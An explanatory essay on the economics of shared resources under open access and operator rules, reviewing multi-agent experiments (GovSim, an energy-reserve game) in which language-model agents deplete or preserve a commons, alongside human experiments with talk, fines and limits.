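# Open-access commons experiments with AI agents and real resources run by an operator

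## Open access, operators and the ways to ration a shared resource

A common-pool resource is one that many people use, where each user's take leaves less for the others and keeping users out is difficult or expensive. Fishing grounds, pastures and groundwater are the standard examples. Economists have studied such resources formally since the 1950s, mostly to find out when users ruin or waste them and which rules prevent it. More recently, researchers have run experiments that replace the fishers and herders with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that choose and carry out actions by themselves. Often each agent may take as much as it likes. Agents used outside the laboratory also share resources, such as computing time, code hosting and access to the models themselves. These resources have an operator, the organisation that controls access and sets the terms of use.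 The operator's allocator is the rule or software it uses to decide who gets how much, and when.

### The resource and the regime

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote in 1990 that keeping people away from a common-pool resource is "costly (but not impossible)", in a definition that *Commons Titles and Rent* quotes. In practice, people may or may not be kept away. Under open access, no one has the right or the means to refuse or limit anyone's use. Open access is an arrangement among people rather than a kind of resource, so the same lake can be under open access in one decade and strict quotas in the next.

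In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the most famous text on the subject, the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, while all the herders share the cost of the overgrazing, so every herder goes on adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, find that Hardin confused a scarce resource with the way people govern it, and open access with a commons. The pasture in his example is ruined because it is open to all, and the nature of the resource has little to do with it.

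Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, recalled that in English, German and Roman law, common property belonged to a group of people who had equal rights to use it and could exclude everybody else. Many economists called the fish of the high seas common property, which by that definition was a contradiction because nobody owned them. European villages that held pasture in common opened and closed it on set dates, allowed grazing only by day, and let a household bring only as many animals as it could feed from its own means at night and out of season. Where these rules were too weak, villages limited each household to a fixed number of animals, for example one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. The English called this stinting. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop picked cases that suit their argument, and a sceptic could list many fisheries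 that were emptied. But Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, reviewed the evidence from the 22 years since Hardin's essay and also reported a surprising number of cases in which users had restricted access and made their own rules.

"Rules" is still a coarse word, because a user may have to obey rules without any say in them. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, separate five rights:

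- access, the right to enter;
- withdrawal, the right to take something out;
- management, the right to decide how others may use and improve the resource;
- exclusion, the right to decide who may enter;
- alienation, the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

Someone with only the rights of access and withdrawal is an "authorised user". A "proprietor" also has the rights of management and exclusion, and an "owner" has all of these plus the right of alienation. Salmon and herring fishers in Alaska are authorised users. They hold permits and may even sell them, but a commission decides how many permits there are, and the fishers do not write the rules. The cod fishers of Newfoundland are proprietors, since they run the lottery for fishing berths themselves and admit only people from their own community. A customer who rents computing time is in roughly the same position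 as the Alaskan fishers, and the operator holds the other rights.

Some resources are open to more or less everyone, but under constraints that apply equally. Benkler, in *Commons Unmodified*, treats these as a separate class. Anyone may drive on a highway, for example, but the same traffic rules bind every driver. A website that serves any visitor but caps each one at the same number of pages an hour also belongs to this class. It is not open access in the sense used here, because someone limits use.

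### Stocks and flows

The effect of overuse depends on how the resource renews itself. A stock resource is one whose future supply depends on how much is left, such as fish in a lake, trees in a forest or water in an aquifer. If users take too much this year, there is less to breed from or pump next year. A stock collapses when it falls too low to recover. A flow resource regains its capacity each period, however much people used before. If too many programs use a server in one hour, requests queue, slow down or fail during that hour, but the server has the same capacity the next hour.

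GovSim simulates a fishery shared by AI agents. Its stock of fish can run out, so researchers can report a survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the final round. Server time has no stock to run out, so it has no survival rate, and findings about collapse do not carry over to it without further argument. Findings about waste do carry over, because users can lose a great deal of value on a resource that never runs down. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, points out that Hardin worried about physical exhaustion of the resource, whereas earlier economists who analysed the problem counted lost value.

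### Ways to ration

An operator can limit use with a quota, a rate limit, a price, an auction or a penalty. A quota gives each user a fixed amount for a season or a month and lets the user decide when to take it. A rate limit caps how many requests or units one user may make in a given time, often a minute or less. It limits bursts, but a patient user can still take a lot in total. A price lets users choose how much to take, and those who value the use at less than the price stay away. In an auction, users state what they would pay and the operator sets the price from their bids, most simply at the clearing price, where the amount users ask for equals the amount available. A penalty takes something from a user who has broken one of the other rules, and it deters only as far as the operator detects the breach. Schlager and Ostrom hold that a law or regulation becomes a rule only once someone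 enforces it. Users can also make a side agreement about who gets what, outside the operator's rules.

Which quantity the operator limits matters a good deal. Fishing authorities long limited time, through closed seasons. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop report that as fish prices rose and boats improved, fleets could in extreme cases take the whole sustainable catch in a few weeks, after which men and gear lay idle and the owners lobbied for a longer season. The two proposed limiting the catch itself, with a quota for each fisher that adds up to the desired total, and thought it might be wise to let fishers sell their quotas. California took a similar approach to groundwater. Its courts divided a basin's safe yield among the pumpers in proportion to past use, and usually exempted small household wells. Dividing by past use is easy to defend in court, but it favours whoever pumped most before the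 court stepped in.

### One example in numbers

Suppose that n users share a server and each earns 24 − n from it in a period. Each additional user slows the server slightly and lowers each of the others' earnings by one unit. The i-th user could earn i elsewhere, so the first gives up 1 by using the server and the twentieth gives up 20. The server is a flow resource, so use in one period doesn't reduce what is available in the next.

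The sums stay round if we treat users as a divisible quantity, like hours of use. Then n users together give up n²/2 elsewhere, which is the area under a line that rises from 0 to n. The total gain from the resource is what the users earn on it less what they give up:

total gain = n(24 − n) − n²/2 = 24n − 1.5n²

A toll does not enter this formula, since it only moves money from users to the operator.

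Under open access, users keep joining as long as they earn more from the server than from their alternative. Entry stops at 12 users, when earnings per user, 24 − n, equal the last user's alternative, n. Each user then earns 12, for a total of 144. They give up 72 elsewhere, so the total gain is 72, all of which goes to the users. But total earnings from the server, n(24 − n), peak at 12 users, so the last user adds nothing to them while giving up 12 elsewhere. That user breaks even only because the 12 comes out of the other users' earnings.

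The total gain is greatest at 8 users, where its slope, 24 − 3n, is zero. An operator can reach that number with a toll of 8, because 24 − n − 8 = n holds at n = 8. The toll works because it exactly equals the harm that one more user does to the eight already present. Each user now earns 16 and keeps 8 after paying the toll. Total earnings are 128 and the users give up 32, so the total gain rises to 96. The operator collects 64 of it, and the users are left with a net gain of 32.

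An operator that maximizes revenue charges more. To attract n users, it must set the toll at 24 − 2n, so its revenue is n(24 − 2n), which peaks at 6 users and a toll of 12. Each user earns 18 and keeps 6 after the toll. Total earnings are 108 and the users give up 18, so the total gain is 90, of which the operator takes 72 and the users keep 18.

A quota can achieve the same result without a toll, but only if the places go to the 8 users with the poorest alternatives. Suppose the operator gives away 8 places by lottery. Each place is worth 16, so everyone with an alternative worth less than 16 applies, and winners give up 8 on average. The total gain is 8 × (16 − 8) = 64, less than under open access. If the winners can sell their places, the price settles at 8 and the 8 users with the poorest alternatives end up on the server. The total gain is again 96, but this time it all goes to the users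 and the lottery winners.

| Rule | Users on the server | Earnings of each, before any toll | Total gain | Kept by users | Kept by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 12 | 12 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Toll of 8 | 8 | 16 | 96 | 32 | 64 |
| Toll of 12 | 6 | 18 | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| 8 places by lottery, no resale | 8 | 16 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 8 places by lottery, resale allowed | 8 | 16 | 96 | 96 | 0 |

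(With whole users in place of a divisible quantity the first three totals are 66, 92 and 87, in the same order.)

### Who keeps the surplus

The gap between 72 and 96 is a mild case of what Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, described for fisheries. Gordon traced overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, which is what a resource brings in beyond the users' costs, including their forgone earnings. Because nobody owns the fishing ground, nobody can collect its rent, and in Gordon's model fishers keep arriving until they have competed all of it away. The users in the example still keep 72 because they differ, and Karpoff notes that the loss is complete only when users are alike. If every user had the same alternative of 12, then 12 users would come, each would earn 12, and the total gain would be zero. A toll of 6 would leave 6 users earning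 18 each before the toll, for a total gain of 36, all of which would go to the operator. The users get nothing beyond their alternative in either case, so the toll leaves them no worse off. Here the toll that brings in the most revenue is also the efficient one, because with n users, revenue and total gain are both n(12 − n). The operator's interest can conflict with the users' only when their alternatives are unequal.

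When users are unequal, a change from open access to efficient private ownership leaves them worse off, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974. *The distributive impact of privatization*, a text from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, presents the proof in one diagram. Under open access, each user receives the average product of all users. An owner who hires from the same group pays each worker the marginal product, which is lower than the average when the resource is crowded, and hires fewer of them. Charging a toll has the same effect, as Baker and Conning (2026) observe in *A Model of Enclosures*. In the example, n users together keep n²/2, so a toll that reduces their number also reduces the total they keep. With the toll of 8, they lose 40. The eight who stay lose 32, since each keeps 8 instead of 12, and the four who leave lose the other 8. Weitzman wrote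 that users in this position have good reason to resist an efficient reform "unless they get a specific kickback in one form or another".

The operator's 64 is enough for that. Divided equally among the original 12 users, it gives each 5⅓. Those who stay then have 13⅓ instead of 12, and those who left have at least 13⅓, counting what they earn elsewhere. *A Public Ownership Resolution of the Tragedy of the Commons* (Roemer, 1989) considers a scheme of this type for a lake, in which fishers receive their marginal product plus an equal share of the profits. The payment must not depend on how much a user currently uses. If the operator gave each admitted user 8 back, the refund would cancel the toll and the number of users would go back to 12. An operator can also compensate users in kind, as Google does with the credits it returns to users in its internal market for AI chips.

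If the operator keeps the revenue, its incentive to take control is too strong, because it collects 64 while the total gain rises by only 24, from 72 under open access to 96. The lecture notes *Property rights and wages in general equilibrium* derive this gap in general form and quote Paul Samuelson's observation that landlords collect more in rent than society gains in output. Control also requires spending on meters, fences, staff and disputes. If this costs 40, the operator still clears 24 and goes ahead, but the total gain is then 96 − 40 = 56, less than under open access. Baker and Conning call the extreme form a "tragedy of enclosure", a race in which the claimants spend the surplus on capturing it.

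Weitzman's result has limits. De Meza and Gould (1987), in *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource*, show that in several cases everyone who loses free access can end up better off without compensation, even when the new owner gains monopoly power. This could happen, for example, if control improves the resource. Suppose the operator buys a faster server, on which each user earns A − n. The efficient toll then leaves A/3 users. Since users keep n²/2, they do better than under open access if there are more than 12 of them, which requires an A above 36. An operator that maximises revenue serves only A/4 users, so A must exceed 48, twice the old figure. Baker and Conning find a similar threshold for land. Enclosed land employs more people than it did when open if its productivity is multiplied by more than 1/α, where α is the percentage by which output grows when labour grows by one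 per cent. With α at two-thirds, the value used in their diagrams, productivity must rise by more than 50 per cent.

An operator may improve a stock resource, such as a fishing lake, just by limiting its use, because a protected lake holds more fish. Baland and Bjorvatn (2009), in *On the Distributive Impact of Privatizing the Commons*, derive conditions under which both the traditional users and the new owners of a renewable resource gain. A server has no stock that can regrow, so its operator has to pay for any improvement.

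The example also has only one server and fixed alternatives. Samuelson (1993) explains in *Tragedy of the Commons* that when several resources are open, people spread out until average earnings are equal everywhere, although marginal earnings should be equal instead. Good sites end up with too many users, while poor ones may have too many or too few. De Meza and Gould (1985) show in *Free access vs private ownership* that a poor site can attract fewer users when it is free than when a private owner charges for it. Light use of one free resource therefore does not prove that its users are holding back. Users turned away by a toll may also move to a free server, where they lower everyone's earnings.

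An experiment in which AI agents take as much as they like corresponds to the first row of the table. The later rows have the same users and the same server, but their results depend on what the operator limits, what it wants and what it does with the money. How much can we still learn from agents' behaviour under open access once an operator sets the terms? And when the total gain rises, do the users receive any of the increase?

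## Two experiments in which AI agents may take what they like

In GovSim, as in the first row of that table, nobody can limit what anyone takes. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the simulation to test whether groups of language models can preserve a shared resource with nobody in charge. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, ran a related test with a store of electricity instead of a lake. They also calculated what rational users would do under the same rules, which helps to separate the effect of open access from the agents' failings.

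### The rules of GovSim

Five agents, normally copies of one model, fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they decide privately and simultaneously how much to catch, and each may choose anything up to the whole stock. The catches then become public and the agents discuss them in ordinary language. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can catch anything more. A run lasts at most twelve months. The prompts explain the rules without recommending greed or restraint. Two other versions apply the same mathematics to sheep on a pasture and to factories on a river.

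Because the remaining fish double each month, the group can catch half the stock every month without shrinking it. When the lake is full, half is 50 tons, or 10 for each agent, and an agent that catches 10 every month ends the year with 120. If each agent takes 12 tons from a full lake instead, 40 tons remain, and they double to only 80.

| Month | Stock at the start | Catch of all five | Fish left | After doubling |
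|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The lake is empty in the third month. Each agent has caught 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 tons, about a quarter of the 120 it could have caught sustainably. The excess was only 2 tons per agent, but each fish caught too early also reduces every later doubling. The damage was easy to repair at first, since a catch of 6 tons each in month two would have refilled the lake.

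One careless agent is enough to empty the lake. If four agents take 10 tons a month and the fifth takes 12, the stock at the start of each month is 100, 96, 88, 72 and then 40 tons, and the lake is empty in month five. The fifth agent then has at most 60 tons, half of what it would have caught by taking 10 throughout. So even a purely selfish agent has no reason to take 12, unless it expects the others to overfish anyway or the game to end soon.

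### Survival in 2024, and the reasons for failure

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-4o did best, with the resource lasting all twelve months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3 per cent). The survival rate was 46.7 per cent for Claude-3 Opus, 40 per cent for GPT-4-turbo, 20 per cent for Qwen-110B and 6.7 per cent for GPT-4. With the other models the resource never lasted the year, and several of them emptied it in the first month of every run, which left each agent with 20 tons on average.

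Those models are long out of date, but why they failed still matters. In a separate test, each model had to choose a sustainable catch alone. None managed this in more than 30 per cent of cases, and the scores accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. Piatti and colleagues then added one sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, which they calculated for the agents. On average, the resource lasted four months longer.

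They had taken the idea from moral philosophy, where people test an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, repeated the experiment with small open models and attributed most of the improvement to the number in the sentence and little of it to the moral idea. Many of the early collapses therefore look like arithmetic mistakes. An operator could prevent some of them by publishing the right number, even if it enforced nothing.

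Discussion also helped. Without the monthly discussion, the four strongest models overused the resource by 22 per cent. But discussion did little to protect the group from an outsider. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch in month four and the others then persuaded it to take less. They could only use persuasion because they had no way to exclude the newcomer or take back its catch.

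### Replications and newer models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ran the fishery three times per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 survived every run, while GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama, Mistral and Qwen models failed every one. Among the survivors, GPT-4o's agents made poorer use of the lake than GPT-4-turbo's, catching 71 tons each against 120.

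Mixed groups survived less often as the number of weak agents rose. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one weak agent, GPT-4o-mini, lasted all twelve months in every run. With two weak agents, the group survived one run in three, and with three or four it never did. The rules contribute to this, because the first harvest comes before the first discussion, so a group with enough overfishers ruins the lake before anyone can object.

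Curvo and colleagues also reversed the game, so that agents sharing a house had to remove rubbish before it made the place unlivable. The underlying mathematics was the same, but five of the eight models that had ruined the lake in every run now survived every run. A model's survival rate in the fishery therefore depends partly on how it represents fisheries, and may not carry over to a server.

Model size mattered less than the 2024 results suggested. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original figures but found that models trained specifically for reasoning did better than general models of similar size. Silverio and colleagues found that a model with only 14 billion parameters could keep the lake sustainable.

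*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) provides the most useful recent figures, from eight newer models with five runs each. Rehm also let agents vote on laws, but the runs discussed here had no laws. The game differs from the original only in that each agent needs 7 tons a round to stay alive and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short.

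| Model | Runs that reached round 12 | Runs in which nobody starved as well | Share of the possible catch taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 60% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 80% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 60% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 80% | 60% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 60% | 55.5% |
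| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 0% | 58.8% |

Across all models, 72.5 per cent of the runs reached round 12. With five runs per model the individual rates are rough, but the spread is too wide to be noise, from Haiku's average of 2.6 rounds to GPT-5.4 Mini, which reached round 12 in every run. The Mistral Large 3 group never took more than the sustainable amount, yet on average only 1.6 of its five agents were alive at the end, although the lake could have fed all five. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents took 70 per cent of the possible catch, which is what five agents get at exactly 7 tons each. The survival rate of runs measures neither starvation among the agents nor unused yield. On a server, where unused capacity is lost for good, excessive caution would also be wasteful.

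Newer models still often fail to sustain the resource when they can't discuss it. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B play without messages. Agents that simply reasoned about the situation and acted kept the fishery going for an average of 46.5 per cent of the twelve rounds, and averaged 26.5 per cent across the three versions of the game. When a prompt made each agent first work out how the group should divide the resource, the average rose to 85.2 per cent. Prompts that told agents to predict one another gave mixed results, and one did worse than no prediction. Yuan and colleagues think that agents treat the expectation that others will harvest as a reason to harvest first.

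### Hundreds of agents

Nearly all of this work uses very small groups; *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, has three or five agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied larger groups by having short programs play in place of the models, which takes very little compute. They asked each model once for a strategy, either "collective" or "selfish", and had the same model turn it into a program.

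In the resource game, each player takes either a full share of the stock or half a share. If everyone takes half, the remaining half of the stock grows back completely. If everyone takes a full share, nothing remains and the game is effectively over. When players choose differently, a small remainder can almost triple in a round. If a proportion c of the players take half a share, they leave c/2 of the stock, which grows to at most 1.5c of the stock's size before the round. So the stock can last only if more than two-thirds of the players take half a share.

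Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of others with higher earnings. On a scale from zero for the worst possible result to 100 per cent for the best, the population settled at 91 per cent when users played in groups of four and at 15 per cent when they played in groups of 64. A group of four will sometimes consist entirely of cooperative players, who do well, so others copy them. If half the population is cooperative, one in 16 groups of four is entirely cooperative, while a group of 64 almost never is.

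The fall from 91 to 15 depends on the assumptions about imitation, and the players could neither talk nor revise their programs. Large groups could also do worse without any selfish strategies. Groups of 64 using only Gemini's collective strategies reached about half of the best result, while groups using Claude's or GPT's still did well. GovSim's five fishers, who can talk to each other, are probably the wrong model for a service with thousands of anonymous customers, and too optimistic a one.

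### The energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four agents manage the electricity supply of four users, who also produce some themselves. Each agent has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it can do without. Even if it stores the whole surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short every night, or 11 kWh for the four together. To cover the shortfall, it can draw on a shared reserve, switch off some of its load, or buy expensive power from the grid. It can also put part of its surplus into the reserve.

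The instructions tell each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. They warn that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but do not tell it to preserve the reserve. The agents cannot talk to each other or see what the others withdraw, and they don't know that the run ends after 24 rounds.

The reserve holds K = 60 kWh when new and starts half full. Each day it gains

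renewal = r × S × (1 − S/K)

where S is the amount in it and r the regeneration rate. Renewal is zero when the reserve is empty or full and peaks at rK/4 when it is half full. (GovSim's lake also adds the most fish when the agents leave it half full.) Heavy use wears the capacity down a little, as in an ageing battery.

The experiment varies only r, which changes the ratio of demand to peak renewal. At a ratio of 0.8, the reserve can renew 13.75 kWh a day, more than the 11 kWh the agents need from it. At 1.0 the two are equal. Peak renewal falls to 10 kWh at 1.1 and 9.17 kWh at 1.2, so the reserve can't meet the agents' full demand indefinitely. Even at 1.2, the group would have to give up only 1.83 kWh a round, less than half a kWh for each agent.

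Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues score each run by its reserve gap. They measure how far the reserve is below half full at the end of each night, as a fraction of the half-full level, and average the results. The gap is 0 if the reserve never drops below half full and 1 if it is always empty.

| Demand ÷ peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
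| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

Each figure is the mean of ten runs. In all three families, every run at 1.1 had a larger gap than every run at 1.0. At 1.2 the reserve ended almost empty in 29 of 30 runs, and it did not recover because an empty reserve renews nothing. More reasoning effort reduced the gap only for Gemini, from 0.455 to 0.102.

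Rehm's runs without laws support the same conclusion. When the lake kept its full capacity, the agents' needs were 0.7 times the sustainable catch, and 72.5 per cent of runs lasted. When the capacity shrank until needs exceeded the sustainable catch, by 8 per cent in one version and 25 per cent in another, only 20 per cent lasted. Agents that look responsible when fish are plentiful may simply not have had to choose between meeting their needs and preserving the stock.

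It is less clear how much harm the empty reserve did. At 1.2, the agents bought between 17 and 40 kWh of grid power per run, nearly all of it in the second half. That is only 2 to 4 per cent of the 960 kWh they needed at night. They presumably switched off most of the flexible load once the reserve was empty, and the grid figure does not include that loss.

### What rational users would have done

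The two calculated benchmarks are evidence against reading the depletion as a case of Hardin's pasture, despite the resemblance. In the first, a planner chooses a single policy for all four users based on the welfare of the whole group. In the second, access is open and each user picks the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do, until nobody can gain much by changing. Both depend on the discount factor, the weight a user gives to the next round relative to the present one. A loss ten rounds away counts for 60 per cent of an immediate loss at a discount factor of 0.95, and for 35 per cent at 0.90.

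With a discount factor of 0.95, both the planner and the self-interested users keep the reserve at least half full at all four ratios. This is because, if all share the burden, each user gives up less than half a kWh a round by holding back, but loses the full 2.75 kWh when the reserve is empty. Selfishness under open access is therefore not enough to explain what the agents did.

At a discount factor of 0.90, the planner still preserves the reserve, but self-interested users now drain it, with gaps of 0.356 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.582 at 1.2. The agents' gaps match those of self-interested users with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behaved like "impatient optimisers". They add that this describes the outcome and does not measure anything inside the models, since poor planning or a limited understanding of how the reserve renews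 could produce the same result.

The impatience account fits a further test poorly. With faster renewal and higher demand, again at a ratio of 1.2, the agents' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72, whereas self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.193.

A cruder description fits Grok better, in which each agent stores its whole surplus and every night requests whatever it still lacks, regardless of the reserve. By the equation above, ignoring wear and at a ratio of 1.2, requests would then average 1.11 times peak renewal over the first twelve rounds, the reserve would be practically empty after round 14, and the gap would be 0.576. In Grok's actual runs, requests averaged 1.11 times peak renewal, the reserve lasted 14.3 rounds on average, and the gap was 0.576. Its agents seem to have ignored the reserve until it was gone. Gemini's and GPT's agents made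 it last until rounds 17 and 20 on average, so they did something to spare or refill it, but not enough.

The benchmarks are approximate because they assume that users follow a fixed policy and that the game never ends, whereas the agents played 24 rounds. I think the drained reserve is better evidence about these three models, mostly at low reasoning effort, in a situation where covering today's need was the obvious thing to do, than about open access in general.

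### What both designs leave out

Nobody in either experiment can refuse a request. When the energy reserve cannot cover all the requests, every agent gets the same fraction of what it asked for, but this rule takes effect too late to prevent the shortage. Agents pay nothing for fish or for energy from the reserve, though they have to buy energy from the grid once the reserve runs out.

Only GovSim's agents can identify one another. They have names and see who caught how much, so they can complain about overuse. The energy agents see only the state of the reserve. Neither game changes what an agent may take based on its past use, or penalizes it for taking too much. In both games, all agents have the same role and the same right to extract. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) singles out this feature of GovSim and changes it.

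### The claim about rate-limited services

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that the same problem can arise with computing capacity, emergency reserves and rate-limited infrastructure "whose present use changes later availability". Willis and colleagues likewise open with a rate-limited service that many AI assistants share, where heavy use slows everyone down. The comparison depends mostly on the quoted condition, which an ordinary rate-limited service doesn't meet because it is a flow resource.

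A shared monthly allowance is more like the energy reserve. A company's agents could use it up by the 20th and leave one another idle for ten days. But the full allowance returns on the first of the next month, whereas the energy reserve does not renew once it is empty. The result would carry over in full only if overuse slowed the return of capacity and demand exceeded what the service could renew. When demand was below that level, all three models left the reserve alone. An operator can often prevent such a shortfall by adding capacity or raising the price.

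The limits would also have to be too loose. The only limit on withdrawals from the energy reserve was that an agent could not ask for more than it lacked. By the same equation, at a ratio of 1.2, a cap of 2 kWh per agent per night would have kept the reserve about two-thirds full and left each agent without 0.75 kWh of its flexible load. This would work as long as the operator could tell the agents apart. If each agent could pose as two, the cap would no longer restrict them, and the reserve would drain as before.

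## What happens when rules are added to the same game

The 2 kWh cap that would save the energy reserve is only a calculation. It assumes that agents would behave as before except when the cap stopped them. Experimenters can test such assumptions by running the same game with open access and then with a rule. They did this with people decades before anyone tried it with AI agents.

### Talk and fines at Indiana University

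Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, gave each of eight people tokens to invest in every round. A token in a safe market earned five cents. A token in a shared market earned more than that if the group put few tokens there, and less if it put in many. With X tokens in the shared market, the group's net yield, its gain over the safe market in cents, was

net yield = 23X − 0.25X² − 5X = 18X − 0.25X²

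The net yield peaks at 324 cents with 36 tokens. Players who care only about their own earnings should each put in 8 tokens. The total of 64 yields 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the maximum. At 72 tokens the net yield is zero. Each round started afresh, so the market was a flow resource, closer to a server than to GovSim's lake.

In the baseline, players couldn't speak to each other and learned only the group's total. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that groups with 10 tokens per person reached 37 per cent of the maximum, about what theory predicts. Groups with 25 tokens per person reached −3 per cent, so they would have earned more by leaving the shared market alone. In theory, a self-interested player stops at 8 tokens with either allowance, but the larger one let a group put in up to 200 tokens instead of 80, which made mistakes far more damaging. An operator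 may therefore benefit from a cap on use, even one set higher than sensible users would ever reach.

Many players invested more in the shared market if it had just paid over five cents a token, and less if it had not, so yields rose and fell in waves. In 1997 Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with similar rules of thumb, and they produced the same waves and the same gap between the two allowances. This kind of overuse can happen without greed or calculation. Grok's agents, which seem to have ignored the energy reserve until it was gone, may be another example.

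The researchers then added rules to the game with 25 tokens.

| Rule | Net yield, share of maximum | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | −3% |
| Fines, no talk | 39% | gain wiped out |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 62% |
| One talk, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Fines that the group chose itself | 93% | – |

When talk was allowed, players held a face-to-face discussion and then invested in private. They invested more than they had agreed in only 13 per cent of decisions, although nobody enforced the promises and standard theory therefore predicts that talk has no effect. When each player had 10 tokens, they did so in 5 per cent of decisions, and groups came close to the maximum return.

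To fine someone, a player paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents, and the person fined lost 10 to 80 cents. In theory, nobody should pay, because one person bears the cost of a fine that benefits the whole group. Players often paid anyway, mostly to fine heavy investors. But a few heavy investors took revenge on light investors they suspected of having fined them. Without communication, the fees and fines cost as much as the players gained from restraint. A group that has never discussed how much each player should invest probably also disagrees about who deserves a fine.

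For the last row of the table, the researchers invited experienced players back and let each group decide whether to have fines and how large they should be. Four of the six groups adopted fines. They reached 93 per cent and broke their agreements in 4 per cent of decisions. The two groups without fines reached 56 per cent and broke their agreements in 42 per cent of decisions. The groups that agreed on fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the fines may not explain the whole difference.

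Talk works less well when some users take no part in it. In a variant that Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker published in 2000, two of the eight players did not join the discussion. When these outsiders could invest freely, the net yield was only 6 per cent of the maximum, partly because the other six could blame them for any excess investment and seldom reached an agreement. When the outsiders had to invest between 4 and 12 tokens, the yield was 80 per cent. Each condition had only three groups, but the difference is very large. An operator's cap on a minority of users can apparently protect an agreement among the rest.

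Rocco and Warglien found that communication helped less when players could only exchange messages by computer than when they talked face to face. Still, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that communication helped more than penalties in a computer game where players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens.

### A weak limit in Colombian villages

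In the Indiana experiments, players fined one another, but an operator usually sets the limit itself and checks compliance as far as its budget allows. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) studied such a limit with villagers in three rural areas of Colombia, most of whom depended on local forests.

In groups of eight, the villagers each chose how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. More collecting meant more soil erosion and worse water for everyone. The group did best at one month each, which earned each villager 645 pesos a round. Purely self-interested villagers would have collected for six months each and earned 155 pesos. Average earnings for a session slightly exceeded a day's minimum wage.

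All 14 groups first played at least eight rounds in silence. Nine could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five stayed silent but faced a limit of one month of collecting each. In each round, a villager had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected and fined 100 pesos for every month over the limit, so the expected fine was 6.25 pesos per excess month. That was too little to make a selfish villager obey the limit, but enough in theory to reduce collecting from six months to five and raise earnings from 155 to 268 pesos after fines.

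| | Last 3 rounds before the change | First 3 rounds after it | Last 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit: months each | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 |
| Limit: pesos per round | 403 | 537 | 366 |
| Talk: months each | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 |
| Talk: pesos per round | 369 | 455 | 470 |

At first the limit worked better than talk, and average collecting time fell below two months in the first round after it was introduced. Then villagers learned how rarely anyone paid a fine, and they saw from the announced totals that others were breaking the limit. By the end they collected exactly as much as before. The groups that could talk improved less at first but kept their improvement. An operator that looked only at the first few rounds would have wrongly judged the limit a success.

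Cardenas and colleagues explain the relapse by crowding-out, the idea that an outside rule displaces people's willingness to consider others. They cite a Swiss study in which residents accepted a nuclear waste site about twice as often when nobody offered them compensation. To measure the villagers' consideration for others, they subtracted each villager's actual choice from the choice that would have earned that villager the most, given what the others did. The difference averaged 3.53 months just before the limit took effect and 1.66 at the end, so the villagers had apparently become more selfish.

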